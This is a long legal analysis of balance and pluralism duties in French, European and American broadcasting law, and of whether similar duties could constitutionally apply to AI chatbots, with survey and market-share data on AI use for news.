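France's Constitutional Council addressed the question when parliament was about to privatise TF1, the country's leading public channel. In decision 86-217 DC of 18 September 1986, it allowed the sale but made pluralism of opinion an "objective of constitutional value", a goal that legislation must pursue and that can justify limits on other freedoms. The Council derived this goal from Article 11 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which protects the free communication of ideas. It reasoned that viewers and listeners have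 this freedom too, and that they cannot exercise it unless both public and private broadcasters offer them programmes of differing tendencies. The Italian judges used almost the same words two years later.

The Council treated broadcasting differently from other media because of its technical constraints and considerable influence. It also struck down the law's limits on media ownership because they were too weak to prevent concentration, and parliament replaced them within months.

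This reasoning leaves open whether each private channel must be balanced or whether different channels may balance one another. Parliament chose the stricter option, balance within each channel. French law requires the broadcasting regulator, now called Arcom, to ensure that the programmes of radio and television services, including private ones, express a plurality of currents of thought and opinion.

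For many years the regulator checked this mainly by counting how long politicians spoke. Under the rules in force since 2018, the president and the government receive a third of the time, and the parties share the rest according to their political weight. The count left out presenters, columnists and guests without a party. Éric Zemmour, for example, commented on politics almost every evening on the private news channel CNews, but the regulator only began counting his airtime in September 2021, when he was about to run for president.

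CNews belongs to a media group controlled by the businessman Vincent Bolloré. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders complained to the French regulator, Arcom, that CNews had turned from a news channel into an opinion channel, and asked it to issue a formal warning. Arcom refused in April 2022. On 13 February 2024 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, annulled most of that refusal and gave Arcom six months to reconsider the complaint. It held that Arcom must consider the views of everyone who takes part in a channel's programmes, including presenters and columnists. It also held that, to judge whether a channel's news is independent, Arcom must examine how the channel operates as a whole, not just individual broadcasts.

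The judges found that Arcom had measured too little. They did not find that CNews was unbalanced, although many reports presented the decision as a ruling against the channel. The correction makes sense, because a channel could otherwise give every party its exact share of minutes and fill the remaining hours with commentators from one camp. But it also made the regulator's work much harder. Politicians can be counted by party, but a columnist may oppose a wealth tax, support a high inheritance tax and hold no settled view on immigration. To count such people by camp, a public authority would have to keep a record of journalists' opinions, as critics of the ruling feared.

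Arcom tried to avoid this in a decision of July 2024. It looks for a clear and lasting imbalance instead of labelling each speaker, and considers together the range of subjects, the variety of speakers, and whether viewers hear more than one position on a subject. Like the German basic standard, this test tolerates small or brief imbalances. It also leaves the regulator much discretion, since no one can calculate in advance when an imbalance becomes clear and lasting. CNews kept its place on terrestrial television when Arcom selected it for a new licence later that month. Arcom did not select C8, an entertainment channel in the same group.

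### What the European Convention requires of states

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, mainly restricts what governments may do. In *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009), the Court held that it also gives them a duty to act. The applicants were journalists at Moldova's state broadcaster, whose management favoured the governing Communist Party and kept critical subjects and opposition politicians off the air. No other station at the time could offer viewers nationwide a real alternative.

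The Court placed the duty on the state, which it called the ultimate guarantor of pluralism. Moldova had to ensure that television and radio gave the public access to impartial, accurate information and a range of opinion that reflected the country's political diversity. Its laws did too little to protect the public broadcaster from the government, so Moldova had violated Article 10.

In *Centro Europa 7 and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012), the Strasbourg court extended the state's obligation to the private television market. The case arose directly from the failure to enforce the Italian judgments. Centro Europa 7 had received a national licence in July 1999. In 2002 the Corte costituzionale, before which the company had argued as a party, noted that Italy had issued such licences without assigning any frequencies. The company could not start broadcasting until 2009, because a series of transitional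 rules let the existing networks keep using frequencies.

The Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's largest formation, found a violation and awarded the company €10 million. It held that the Convention requires a state to give newcomers effective access to the market, so that the overall content of television reflects the variety of opinion in society. Providing for several channels or giving newcomers a theoretical right to enter is not enough. The judges also warned against letting a powerful economic or political group dominate the audiovisual media. They faulted Italy for keeping a competitor out, but did not require anyone to be balanced.

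### NIT: a private channel loses its licence

Neither case settled whether a state may demand balance from a private channel and close it if it refuses. The Grand Chamber decided that question in *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* on 5 April 2022. NIT was a private television station with national coverage. After the Communists lost power in 2009, it became their main outlet and fiercely criticised the new government.

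Moldova's broadcasting code of 2006 required internal pluralism. A broadcaster that gave airtime to one party had to give airtime to others, and its news had to be accurate and balanced. The broadcasting council monitored NIT's news and found that it favoured the Communists, attacked the government in harsh terms and did not let the people it accused reply.

Over about two years, the council issued public warnings to NIT, barred it from showing advertisements for a time, fined it and temporarily suspended its broadcasts. NIT did not change its news coverage. On 5 April 2012 the council revoked its licence, and the Moldovan courts upheld the decision.

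NIT argued that a private channel may have a political line and that viewers could find other opinions elsewhere. The Grand Chamber answered that internal and external pluralism have to be considered together. If a country has several national broadcasters that really differ, their diversity can make up for one channel's lack of balance. That diversity depends on the range of opinion in their output as a whole, not just on the number of channels. European countries combine the two kinds of pluralism in many ways, so the Court gave each state considerable freedom to choose. A state does not violate the Convention merely by imposing stricter rules on private channels than its neighbours do.

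The scarcity of frequencies mattered to the result. Moldova had only a few with national coverage, and NIT held one of them. With so few available, a channel that serves one party occupies a frequency that others cannot use, which gives the state a reason to ask each licence holder to be open to other views.

Because revoking a licence is the most severe sanction, the Grand Chamber also examined how Moldova had reached that decision. It gave weight to NIT's persistence in breaking the rules despite earlier, lighter penalties. The council had monitored the channel, heard its representatives and given reasons, and NIT could appeal to the courts. The Grand Chamber found insufficient proof that the authorities had acted to silence criticism. NIT could still publish online and could apply for a new licence after a year. By fourteen votes to three, the Grand Chamber found no violation of Article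 10.

The three dissenting judges complained that the majority had ignored the digital era. Even in 2012 Moldovans could watch cable and satellite channels and use the internet, and by the time of the judgment the limited supply of analogue frequencies was a weak reason for demanding balance from each station. The majority relied on the internet when it considered how severely the sanction affected NIT, but paid it little attention when it considered whether viewers needed NIT to be balanced. If NIT could realistically publish online instead, viewers could presumably find other views there too.

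NIT was one-sided, but it was also the government's most prominent opponent on national television. Its closure may have made the average channel more balanced while leaving viewers with less criticism of those in power. The Court could accept the closure only because it trusted the council's independence. A government that controlled its regulator could use the same law and series of penalties to remove an opposition channel.

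### Where the courts agree and differ

In each of these cases, parliament rather than a court created the duty of balance for private companies. The judges then decided whether the law was permissible or whether a regulator had applied it properly. The constitutions and the Convention require a result, which is that a range of opinion reaches the public. All the courts also treat the audience as having a stake in freedom of expression, so the owner's freedom alone did not decide any of these cases. American judges came to give the owner's freedom much more weight.

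The duty could apply to a private broadcaster that was not dominant, such as NIT, and the Italian rules on political debates apply to the smallest national channel as well as to Canale 5. These companies were subject to the duty because each had a licence for one of a small number of places in a medium that the courts considered unusually influential. Where the Italian judges found dominance, they demanded limits on ownership and refused to accept balanced programmes as a substitute. The German court was more willing to accept balanced programmes as a remedy for dominance, as its rule for a sole private broadcaster showed.

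The courts also disagree about whether diversity across channels can excuse bias on one of them. The Strasbourg court accepts that it can, if the diversity is real, but states need not allow this. Under French law, CNews cannot use that excuse, however many channels take the opposite line. In Italy, a private channel may take a political line in its news, but it cannot rely on what RAI or its competitors broadcast to avoid holding a fair debate.

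Courts differ on how much the duty depends on a scarcity of channels. The German judges said in 1981 that the duty to legislate would remain after scarcity ended. Italy's Constitutional Court was more cautious, saying that its 2002 ruling did not prejudge the arrangements for digital television, which would bring more channels. The French Council of State tightened the supervision of CNews in 2024, even though viewers by then had many channels and websites to choose from.

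All of these courts cited the other ground for the duty, television's special influence over its audience. They treated this influence as common knowledge, and none asked for evidence of how much a one-sided channel changes what its viewers believe.

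## Why did American law abandon balance duties, and could it accept them for AI?

American broadcasters once had a balance duty too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, called it the fairness doctrine and described it in a 1949 report. Stations had to give adequate time to public issues and reflect the opposing views fairly. A station that broadcast a talk against a wealth tax also had to broadcast the case for one, at its own expense if no sponsor would pay.

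The station normally chose who would present the other side, but two rules that the FCC wrote down in 1967 made exceptions. If a speaker attacked someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue, the station had to notify that person within a week and offer time to reply. If a station endorsed a candidate, the candidate's rivals could respond on air. A separate law passed by Congress still requires stations that give one candidate airtime to offer the others equal opportunities.

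### Why the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine

In November 1964 the radio station WGCB in Pennsylvania broadcast a 15-minute talk by the preacher Billy James Hargis. He said that the journalist Fred Cook had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication and had written a book to "smear and destroy" the politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered the station to give it to him. The station's owner argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech or of the press.

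The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that if a hundred people want to broadcast and there are ten frequencies, the government has to turn most of them away, and those who get a licence have no better constitutional claim to it than those who don't. The Court also reasoned that because the government could have made several broadcasters share each frequency, it could take the milder step of requiring the licence holder to act as a proxy for the community and make room for other people's views. The Court put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters.

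This is close to the German view that broadcasting freedom exists for audiences as well as broadcasters. But the German judges later stopped basing their reasoning on scarcity, while the American Court based its decision on scarcity and the licence. The American Court also held only that the government may impose the doctrine, not that the Constitution requires it.

The broadcasters warned that stations would drop controversial subjects to avoid giving away airtime. The Court called this danger speculative, since the networks had not said they intended to drop such subjects and the FCC could insist on coverage if they did. It said it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage.

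### Why newspapers were different

Five years later the Court rejected a similar duty for newspapers. In 1972 the Miami Herald had published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature. State law entitled him to a free reply of the same length and prominence, but the newspaper refused to print it.

In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the newspaper. The judges spent six pages on the argument that a few media empires had gained the power to manipulate public opinion, and expressed some sympathy with it. But they held that editors choose what goes into a newspaper, whether they do it fairly or unfairly. They also feared that editors who had to print replies would avoid controversy, an effect the Court had dismissed as speculative in the Red Lion case.

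The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Shapiro, in *Miami Herald Publishing Company v. Tornillo*, notes that many American towns had only one newspaper, so the scarcity argument seems to apply even more strongly to the press. He suggests that the Court may have treated broadcasters differently because the public owns the frequencies while publishers own their presses, but notes that the Court never defended this link between speech rights and property. In Germany, a publisher's local monopoly was a reason for stricter rules when the publisher entered broadcasting.

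Some American scholars opposed this direction in the law. Jerome Barron supported rights of access to the media, and Owen Fiss argued that people should come to see the state as "a friend of speech". The Federalist Society's *FCC's O'Rielly on First Amendment & Fairness Doctrine Dangers* criticises Fiss's position. Tornillo is the more important precedent for AI developers because it protected a company that had no government licence, despite the company's power over its local market.

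### Did the fairness doctrine silence broadcasters?

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the coverage it was meant to promote, and in 1987 it abandoned the doctrine. The law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the FCC's reasoning at length in *"Viewpoint Diversity" Requirements as a New Fairness Doctrine* (2025). Any programme on a controversial issue could lead to a complaint, legal costs, damage to the station's reputation and even the loss of its licence. Because the standard was vague, even a broadcaster who had covered both sides could not be sure of defeating a complaint, so the safest choice was to avoid the subject.

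The doctrine's first part was supposed to prevent this by requiring stations to cover public issues, but the FCC hardly ever enforced it. In a rare exception in 1976, the FCC faulted a West Virginia radio station for ignoring the local controversy over strip mining.

The FCC also found that the doctrine favoured established opinion. Many broadcasters whose licences it had refused or threatened to refuse on fairness grounds held views that much of the public found extreme, so they were more likely to attract complaints. Powerful complainants used the doctrine too. The free speech organisation FIRE says the CIA filed complaints against the network ABC over a report about an alleged plot to kill a former agent.

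The evidence for these findings is mixed. The FCC relied heavily on broadcasters' accounts of their own caution, and broadcasters wanted the doctrine repealed. The agency asked stations to respond to only a small share of the complaints it received, although it argued that even light enforcement could frighten them. Volokh adds that later empirical work linked the repeal to an increase in informational programmes. That is better evidence than the broadcasters' testimony, but AM stations were also switching to talk because music listeners were moving to FM. More talk also doesn't mean a wider range of opinion, and much of the new talk radio leaned conservative. The doctrine probably kept some controversial programmes off the air, but it is much less clear whether the average listener heard fewer views because of it.

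According to Goodman (2008), the law professor Gregory Magarian suggested that a reconstructed fairness doctrine might cure some of the media's deficiencies. The rules on personal attacks and political endorsements outlasted the rest of the doctrine, but the FCC repealed them in 2000 after losing in a federal appeals court (Magarian, 2008).

The regulator repealed the doctrine. Congress had voted to write it into statute in 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. The Supreme Court has never overruled Red Lion, so a balance duty for licensed broadcasters might still be constitutional. It is harder to find a legal basis for imposing such a duty on AI developers, who don't need a licence.

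### Cable channels and social media feeds

Cable companies hold no broadcasting licence, but they often control the only cable into a home. Congress required them to reserve some channels for local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply the looser Red Lion standard to cable because cable does not depend on scarce frequencies. It held that the First Amendment protects a cable company's choice of channels as an editorial activity. The Court still upheld the requirement three years later, in a second decision, by five votes to four.

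The rule survived because Congress wanted to keep local stations in business so that households without cable could still watch television, and because the rule applied whatever opinions those stations broadcast. The cable company's physical control also mattered, since it could cut a station off from its subscribers, whereas a newspaper cannot stop its readers from buying another paper.

In 2021 Texas went further, barring the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. The state said it wanted to correct an imbalance, and its governor accused the companies of silencing conservatives. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this law and a similar one from Florida in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

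The majority reasoned that a platform that ranks, labels and removes posts under its own standards is creating an expressive product, much as a newspaper does with its opinion page. This is true even if the platform accepts nearly everything and no reader would mistake a stranger's post for the company's opinion. The majority also rejected Texas's aim of correcting the balance of views. A state may want the public to have access to many views, and may enforce competition law to that end, but it may not make private speakers carry more of some views to improve the balance. The judges thought that letting the government decide when speech is imbalanced would be worse than any defects in the private market for ideas.

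In 1981 the German judges required legislation because they did not trust the market to produce a full range of opinion, whereas the US Supreme Court in Moody treated the same distrust as an illegitimate reason to change what a private company says. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, attributes this to the Court's shift since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of editors. In Mei's account, the First Amendment now risks becoming a general veto on regulation.

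In Moody, however, the Court did not finally strike down either law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Five of the nine justices joined the whole opinion. Justice Alito, writing for himself and two colleagues who agreed only with the outcome, considered the discussion of platforms non-binding.

The majority also did not decide how to treat an algorithm that gives users whatever their past behaviour suggests they want, without applying any of the company's own standards.

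Lower courts have begun to address that gap. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling, the court treated a platform's decision to block content as protected speech, but not its decision to recommend content.

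### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

A balance duty for AI would raise a First Amendment question only if a model's answers count as speech. As of late 2026, no appellate court appears to have decided whether they do. The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

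Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) reports that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, at least at that early stage. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she let claims about defective design go ahead without deciding the speech question. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

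In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a Georgia court applied ordinary libel law to a false statement by ChatGPT, much as it would have to a publisher's. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI and argues that free speech does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs and legislators to learn from that case. These lawsuits concern harm to people rather than political balance, but a ruling that chatbot output is not speech would affect both.

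Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if a human intends to communicate something by them. They cited an old case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners had to buy a business licence. The judges joked that Blackie was not a person and could speak for himself anyway, as the National Constitution Center recounts.

The comparison is incomplete because nobody trained Blackie on a written policy for political answers. If output were not speech at all, the government could order a model to present both sides of the wealth tax, but it could also order the model to present only one. The digital rights group EFF warns that the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Someone who wants balanced models therefore has reason to hope that the courts reject this view.

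### Whose speech is it?

An AI model has no rights of its own under current law, so a company that objects to a balance duty must show that it restricts a person's or company's speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data, set training goals and decide what a model will refuse to do. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), he added that even decisions about a model's sense of humour and its readiness to contradict users are expressive. Barthold now works for NetChoice, the trade association that brought the Moody case.

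Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a narrower view at the same panel. She said that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not, and that the two are hard to tell apart. Justice Barrett raised a similar problem in Moody. If people decide to remove posts that favour a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about a system that decides for itself what to show.

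Developers can probably prove most easily that they made a choice when the answers are political. OpenAI's sample answer on the wealth tax and Anthropic's training of Claude to sound neither conservative nor liberal reflect decisions about how to present a public issue, and Tornillo protects such decisions. A developer has a weaker claim to protection for a slant that it did not intend and cannot explain. But a duty to correct that slant would have to specify what the corrected answer should look like, and the developer could object to that.

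The deployer may also have a free-speech claim. When a trade union instructs a model to argue the union's case, the answers express the union's opinion. A law that made the model add the employers' case would be hard to distinguish from the Florida law that would have required the Miami Herald to print a candidate's reply.

### Do listeners' rights settle the matter?

Even if neither company had a claim, users might. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In 1965, it struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive Communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold infers that people must also have a right to receive information from a language model, just as they may read Aristotle even though he has no constitutional rights.

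Sunstein (2024) is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*. He argues that the government may not restrict AI because of the viewpoint it expresses, and he considers the rights of listeners crucial to this conclusion. But he acknowledges that the courts have not yet decided whether people have a First Amendment right to hear or read what AI produces.

Listeners' rights are a stronger defence against a ban than against a balance duty, because a ban takes information away, whereas a duty to include the case for the wealth tax gives the reader more of it. Red Lion upheld the fairness doctrine to protect listeners' rights. Barthold quotes the decision's language about the public's right to receive ideas, but considers the decision a mistake and leaves it out of his list of precedents.

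A person who asks an open question about the tax might therefore have little reason to object to a balance duty. Someone who asks for the best argument against the tax, or who chooses a conservative chatbot, would have a stronger objection, because the duty would prevent them from getting what they wanted. Users' rights alone probably would not defeat every balance duty, so a challenge would also have to rely heavily on the developer's editorial rights.

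### What test would a balance duty have to pass?

If output is protected speech, a court would first decide whether the law regulates it based on content. A duty that applies only to contested political questions does, so it would normally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means that would work. Laws that regulate speech for reasons unrelated to its content face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose.

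Neutrality would not distinguish the legislature's duty from Florida's law, which let any candidate demand a reply. Even if the duty applied equally to a model that favoured the tax and one that opposed it, somebody would still have to decide which view was missing from an answer and how much space it deserved.

A balance duty might fail even intermediate scrutiny. In Moody, the Supreme Court assumed that this lighter test applied and still rejected Texas's interest in a better balance. An AI developer would also be in a stronger position than the platforms in one respect, because Texas wanted the platforms to carry other people's posts, while a balance duty would require the developer's own product to write the argument it had left out.

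The legislature could also try to extend Red Lion by arguing that frontier models are scarce because so few companies can afford to train them, and that established developers benefit from their users' habits. When the Court mentioned audience habits in 1969, it was describing advantages that broadcasters owed to the government's choice of licence holders. Developers did not win their users through a government licence, and the high cost of starting a newspaper did not persuade the Court in Tornillo. Turner would fit better if one company controlled a bottleneck that kept other providers from reaching users. It would then support a rule that opened the bottleneck, such as a duty to carry competitors' products, rather than a rule about the output of the company's own model.

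### Would an AI duty repeat the doctrine's faults?

Volokh, writing about universities rather than AI, criticises the recent attempt to make their government funding depend on "viewpoint diversity" among staff. He distinguishes this from viewpoint neutrality. Officials can apply a neutral rule, such as equal time for candidates, to everyone alike without judging their opinions, whereas a diversity rule requires them to decide which opinions are missing. He thinks a diversity rule would probably discourage unorthodox opinions, favour mainstream ones and give officials a way to pressure speakers they dislike, as he says the fairness doctrine did.

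Volokh expects universities to protect themselves by avoiding politics. A chemistry department whose members never discuss climate policy will attract no complaints, but one that hires two outspoken left-wing professors will face demands to hire right-wing ones, even though the first two hires made it more diverse. He admits that this is speculation but thinks it is probably correct.

A developer could avoid the duty in the same way, by having its chatbot refuse to discuss the wealth tax. A legislature might forbid such refusals, but that would revive the part of the fairness doctrine that the FCC rarely managed to enforce. Developers also seem likely to face the same pressure towards orthodoxy. A developer that has to represent the main positions will probably include those of the large parties and omit the proposal to abolish income tax, because few officials would penalise the omission.

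The analogy is weaker in one respect. Presenting the other side took airtime that a radio station could have sold, while a model can add a paragraph at almost no cost, so developers would have less reason to avoid a topic. But they would have more reason to fear complaints, since a station broadcasts one programme at a time and a chatbot produces millions of answers that anyone can save and send to a regulator.

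### Which duties could survive?

A general duty to balance each answer would probably fail, as would a right for parties or interest groups to insert a reply. A duty to argue any side on request resembles the Texas law because it would forbid the developer to refuse because of viewpoint. Moody makes that difficult to defend, even though the user, not the state, would choose the opinion. A compulsory council of social groups with power over the model's political standards has no close American precedent, but it would meet much the same objection because it would hand editorial decisions to outsiders. The government has more freedom when it buys models for its own use, so federal procurement rules on AI neutrality raise different issues.

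Competition law has much better prospects. Moody treats it as a legitimate way to protect the public's access to information, and Turner shows that even a rule requiring companies to carry other speakers can be upheld if its purpose is to keep competitors in the market. Competition law would promote external pluralism without anyone having to judge whether an answer is balanced.

The government could also hold companies to their promises. The First Amendment does not protect false commercial advertising, and Sunstein sees no reason to treat it differently when AI is involved. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity. If a company broke such a promise by secretly instructing its chatbot to oppose the wealth tax, a consumer protection agency could pursue it for deceiving customers. This rule would not apply to a company that openly sold a partisan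 chatbot.

Disclosure duties fall between these and a balance duty. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 decision on lawyers' advertising, the government may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this power extends. One appeals court thought that requiring platforms to explain millions of individual decisions was too burdensome, while another thought the requirement only expanded the platforms' existing complaints process. Mei warns that companies can challenge disclosure rules as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

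The most defensible requirement would therefore be to publish facts a company already has, such as its standing instructions on political topics, which xAI now publishes voluntarily. A duty to explain every answer would be harder to defend because of the burden on the company. A duty to publish an official political bias score would also be harder to defend, because there is no agreed way to measure bias and the company would have to present a disputed judgement about its own product as fact.

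## Do a few AI models now stand between people and information?

The judges who upheld balance duties for broadcasters described a medium with few providers and a very large audience. AI assistants now have a very large audience too. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports that ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in June 2026 and, by OpenAI's count, one billion weekly users in July. In August, Google announced a billion monthly users for its Gemini app. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because a monthly count treats someone who opened the app once like someone who uses it every day. Outside estimates can also be lower. The analytics firm Sensor Tower gave Gemini 662 million monthly users in its 2026 report, according to The American Bazaar, although Google had already claimed 750 million in February.

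In Germany, 59% of people aged 14 and over use AI tools, if only rarely, according to Media Perspektiven's *KI-Tools werden zunehmend genutzt, ihnen wird aber nicht uneingeschränkt vertraut* (2026). Another German survey, ARD MEDIA's *Wahrnehmung von KI in Programm und Werbung* (2026), found that 52% use them at least once a week. But many of these people use them for recipes or computer code, where a balance duty would make no difference.

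### How many people get news from a chatbot?

The best evidence comes from the Reuters Institute, a research centre in Oxford that surveys almost 100,000 internet users in 48 countries each year. In its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news at least weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use ranged from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest.

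Chatbot use for news is below average in Germany. Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026) report in *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026* that 5% of the 2,001 adults surveyed there in January had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, while 59% watched a scheduled television news programme at least once a week and 36% came across news on social media. Among Germans aged 18 to 24, 32% watched television news and 60% came across news on social media. Young Germans have largely turned away from television news, but so far they have moved to Instagram and YouTube much more than to ChatGPT.

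People who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely elsewhere. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. Use was also higher at both political extremes (16% on the far left and 15% on the far right), which the institute attributes partly to those respondents' greater interest in news. The typical user has therefore probably seen a story elsewhere before asking a chatbot about it.

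These surveys probably miss some political use, however, because they define news as current information. Someone who asks whether a wealth tax drives investment abroad may not think of the answer as news. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) also reports that 24% of respondents in six countries used AI each week to look for information more broadly, more than twice the share of the year before. That figure includes many questions with no political content. The share of people who get political information from an assistant in a given week probably lies between the figures for news and this 24%, but nobody seems to have measured it well.

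### A source that comments on other sources

Television and newspapers mostly compete for the same attention, but people often use chatbots after watching or reading the news. In the 2026 survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they asked follow-up questions, the most common news-related use. About a third asked for the latest news, about a third asked for a summary, and 33% asked whether a news source was reliable.

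That last use has no close equivalent in broadcasting, since a television channel does not normally tell each viewer which newspapers to believe. Suppose someone reads an article against the wealth tax and then asks a chatbot whether the newspaper can be trusted. They have consulted two sources, but the chatbot's answer affects how they judge the article. A count of the sources people use will therefore tend to understate the influence of an assistant they use to judge the others.

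How much this matters depends on whether people believe the answers. Only 20% of all respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of users. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust.

Users could also check an answer by opening the articles behind it. Across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, however, so close to half of those users say they click through often. Such self-reports are not very reliable, and people who want to appear careful have a reason to exaggerate.

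### AI answers inside search engines

Many people now read text written by a model without opening a chatbot. Google places summaries called AI Overviews above its ordinary search results, and by March 2026 it had introduced them in every country in the Reuters Institute's survey except France. A separate AI Mode in Google Search, which replaces the list of links with a conversation, has more than a billion monthly users. 林 notes that Google's count for the Gemini app excludes these users.

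For some searches about breaking news, Google shows a row of articles instead of an AI Overview, but it does show Overviews for background questions. A search for this morning's vote on a wealth tax will probably bring up journalism, while a search for whether such taxes work may bring up a paragraph generated by Google's model. The second search matters more for a balance duty because the arguments for and against the tax appear there.

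Other companies have done much the same with their own products. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists Microsoft's Copilot in Windows and Office, Grok on the social network X, and Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Surveys and traffic data on standalone chatbots therefore cover only part of people's use of AI.

### Who provides the answers?

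The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates how often people visit each assistant's website. The marketing firm Momentic compiled these estimates in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which gives the following shares of visits to the seven largest assistants it covers.

| Assistant | Company | Worldwide, October 2026 | Germany, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 56.6% | 62.6% |
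| Gemini | Google | 24.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Grok | xAI | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Web visits leave out mobile apps, which understates Gemini's share in particular because so many people use it on Android phones. In Sensor Tower's figures for apps at the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. The three together account for 89% of time spent in assistant apps, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*. ChatGPT's share varies by about ten percentage points depending on the method, but three American companies account for more than four fifths of use on every measure.

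There are fewer model developers than products. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and trained its own only later, while Perplexity has relied heavily on other companies' models. That leaves five companies in the table whose assistants have always run on their own models. Momentic's ranking omits Meta AI and the large Chinese assistants Doubao, Ernie and Qwen. Adding their developers and Microsoft brings the total to about ten.

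Users do move between these companies. ChatGPT's share of visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then recovered slightly. Its traffic stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits a month over the past year, while Gemini's more than doubled and Claude's rose from 197 million to 1.25 billion. App data from another firm, Apptopia, show a similar fall in ChatGPT's share, from 69.1% to 45.3% in the twelve months to January (Fortune, 2026).

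Economists sometimes express a market's concentration as the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. For the seven assistants, that number rose from about 1.7 in February 2025 to 2.5 in October 2026, so the market has become more competitive but is still very concentrated. Nearly all of the change came from Google and Anthropic. Over the last year Perplexity lost 60% of its visits and Copilot lost 26%, so people who left the leader rarely went to a small provider.

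Shares of visits also vary widely by country. Gemini leads ChatGPT in Italy by 44.8% to 43.5%, and DeepSeek has 32.1% in Russia. Regulators in Italy and Germany would therefore start with different companies.

### What it costs to become another developer

The cost of training helps explain why so few companies develop frontier models. Companies seldom publish what they spend, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

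The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to contradict this trend when it reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. That sum covered the rental value of the chips for the final training run, but not the earlier research and failed experiments that the run depended on. DeepSeek showed that a company can get close to the leading models for much less than the leaders spend, but it probably didn't show that a newcomer could do so for $6 million.

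DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, as several other developers do, so anyone with suitable computers can run them, and retraining them costs very little compared with building them. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years, so they are good enough to discuss a topic such as taxes. DeepSeek's 1.9% of German visits covers only the company's own website and excludes copies that other organisations run on their own servers, so the real use of open models is hard to estimate.

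Renting a closed model is cheap as well. Momentic lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 50 cents per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a 500-word answer on the wealth tax costs well under a tenth of a cent. A trade union or a small newspaper can easily afford its own chatbot, and many organisations already rent models. Google's programming interface handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

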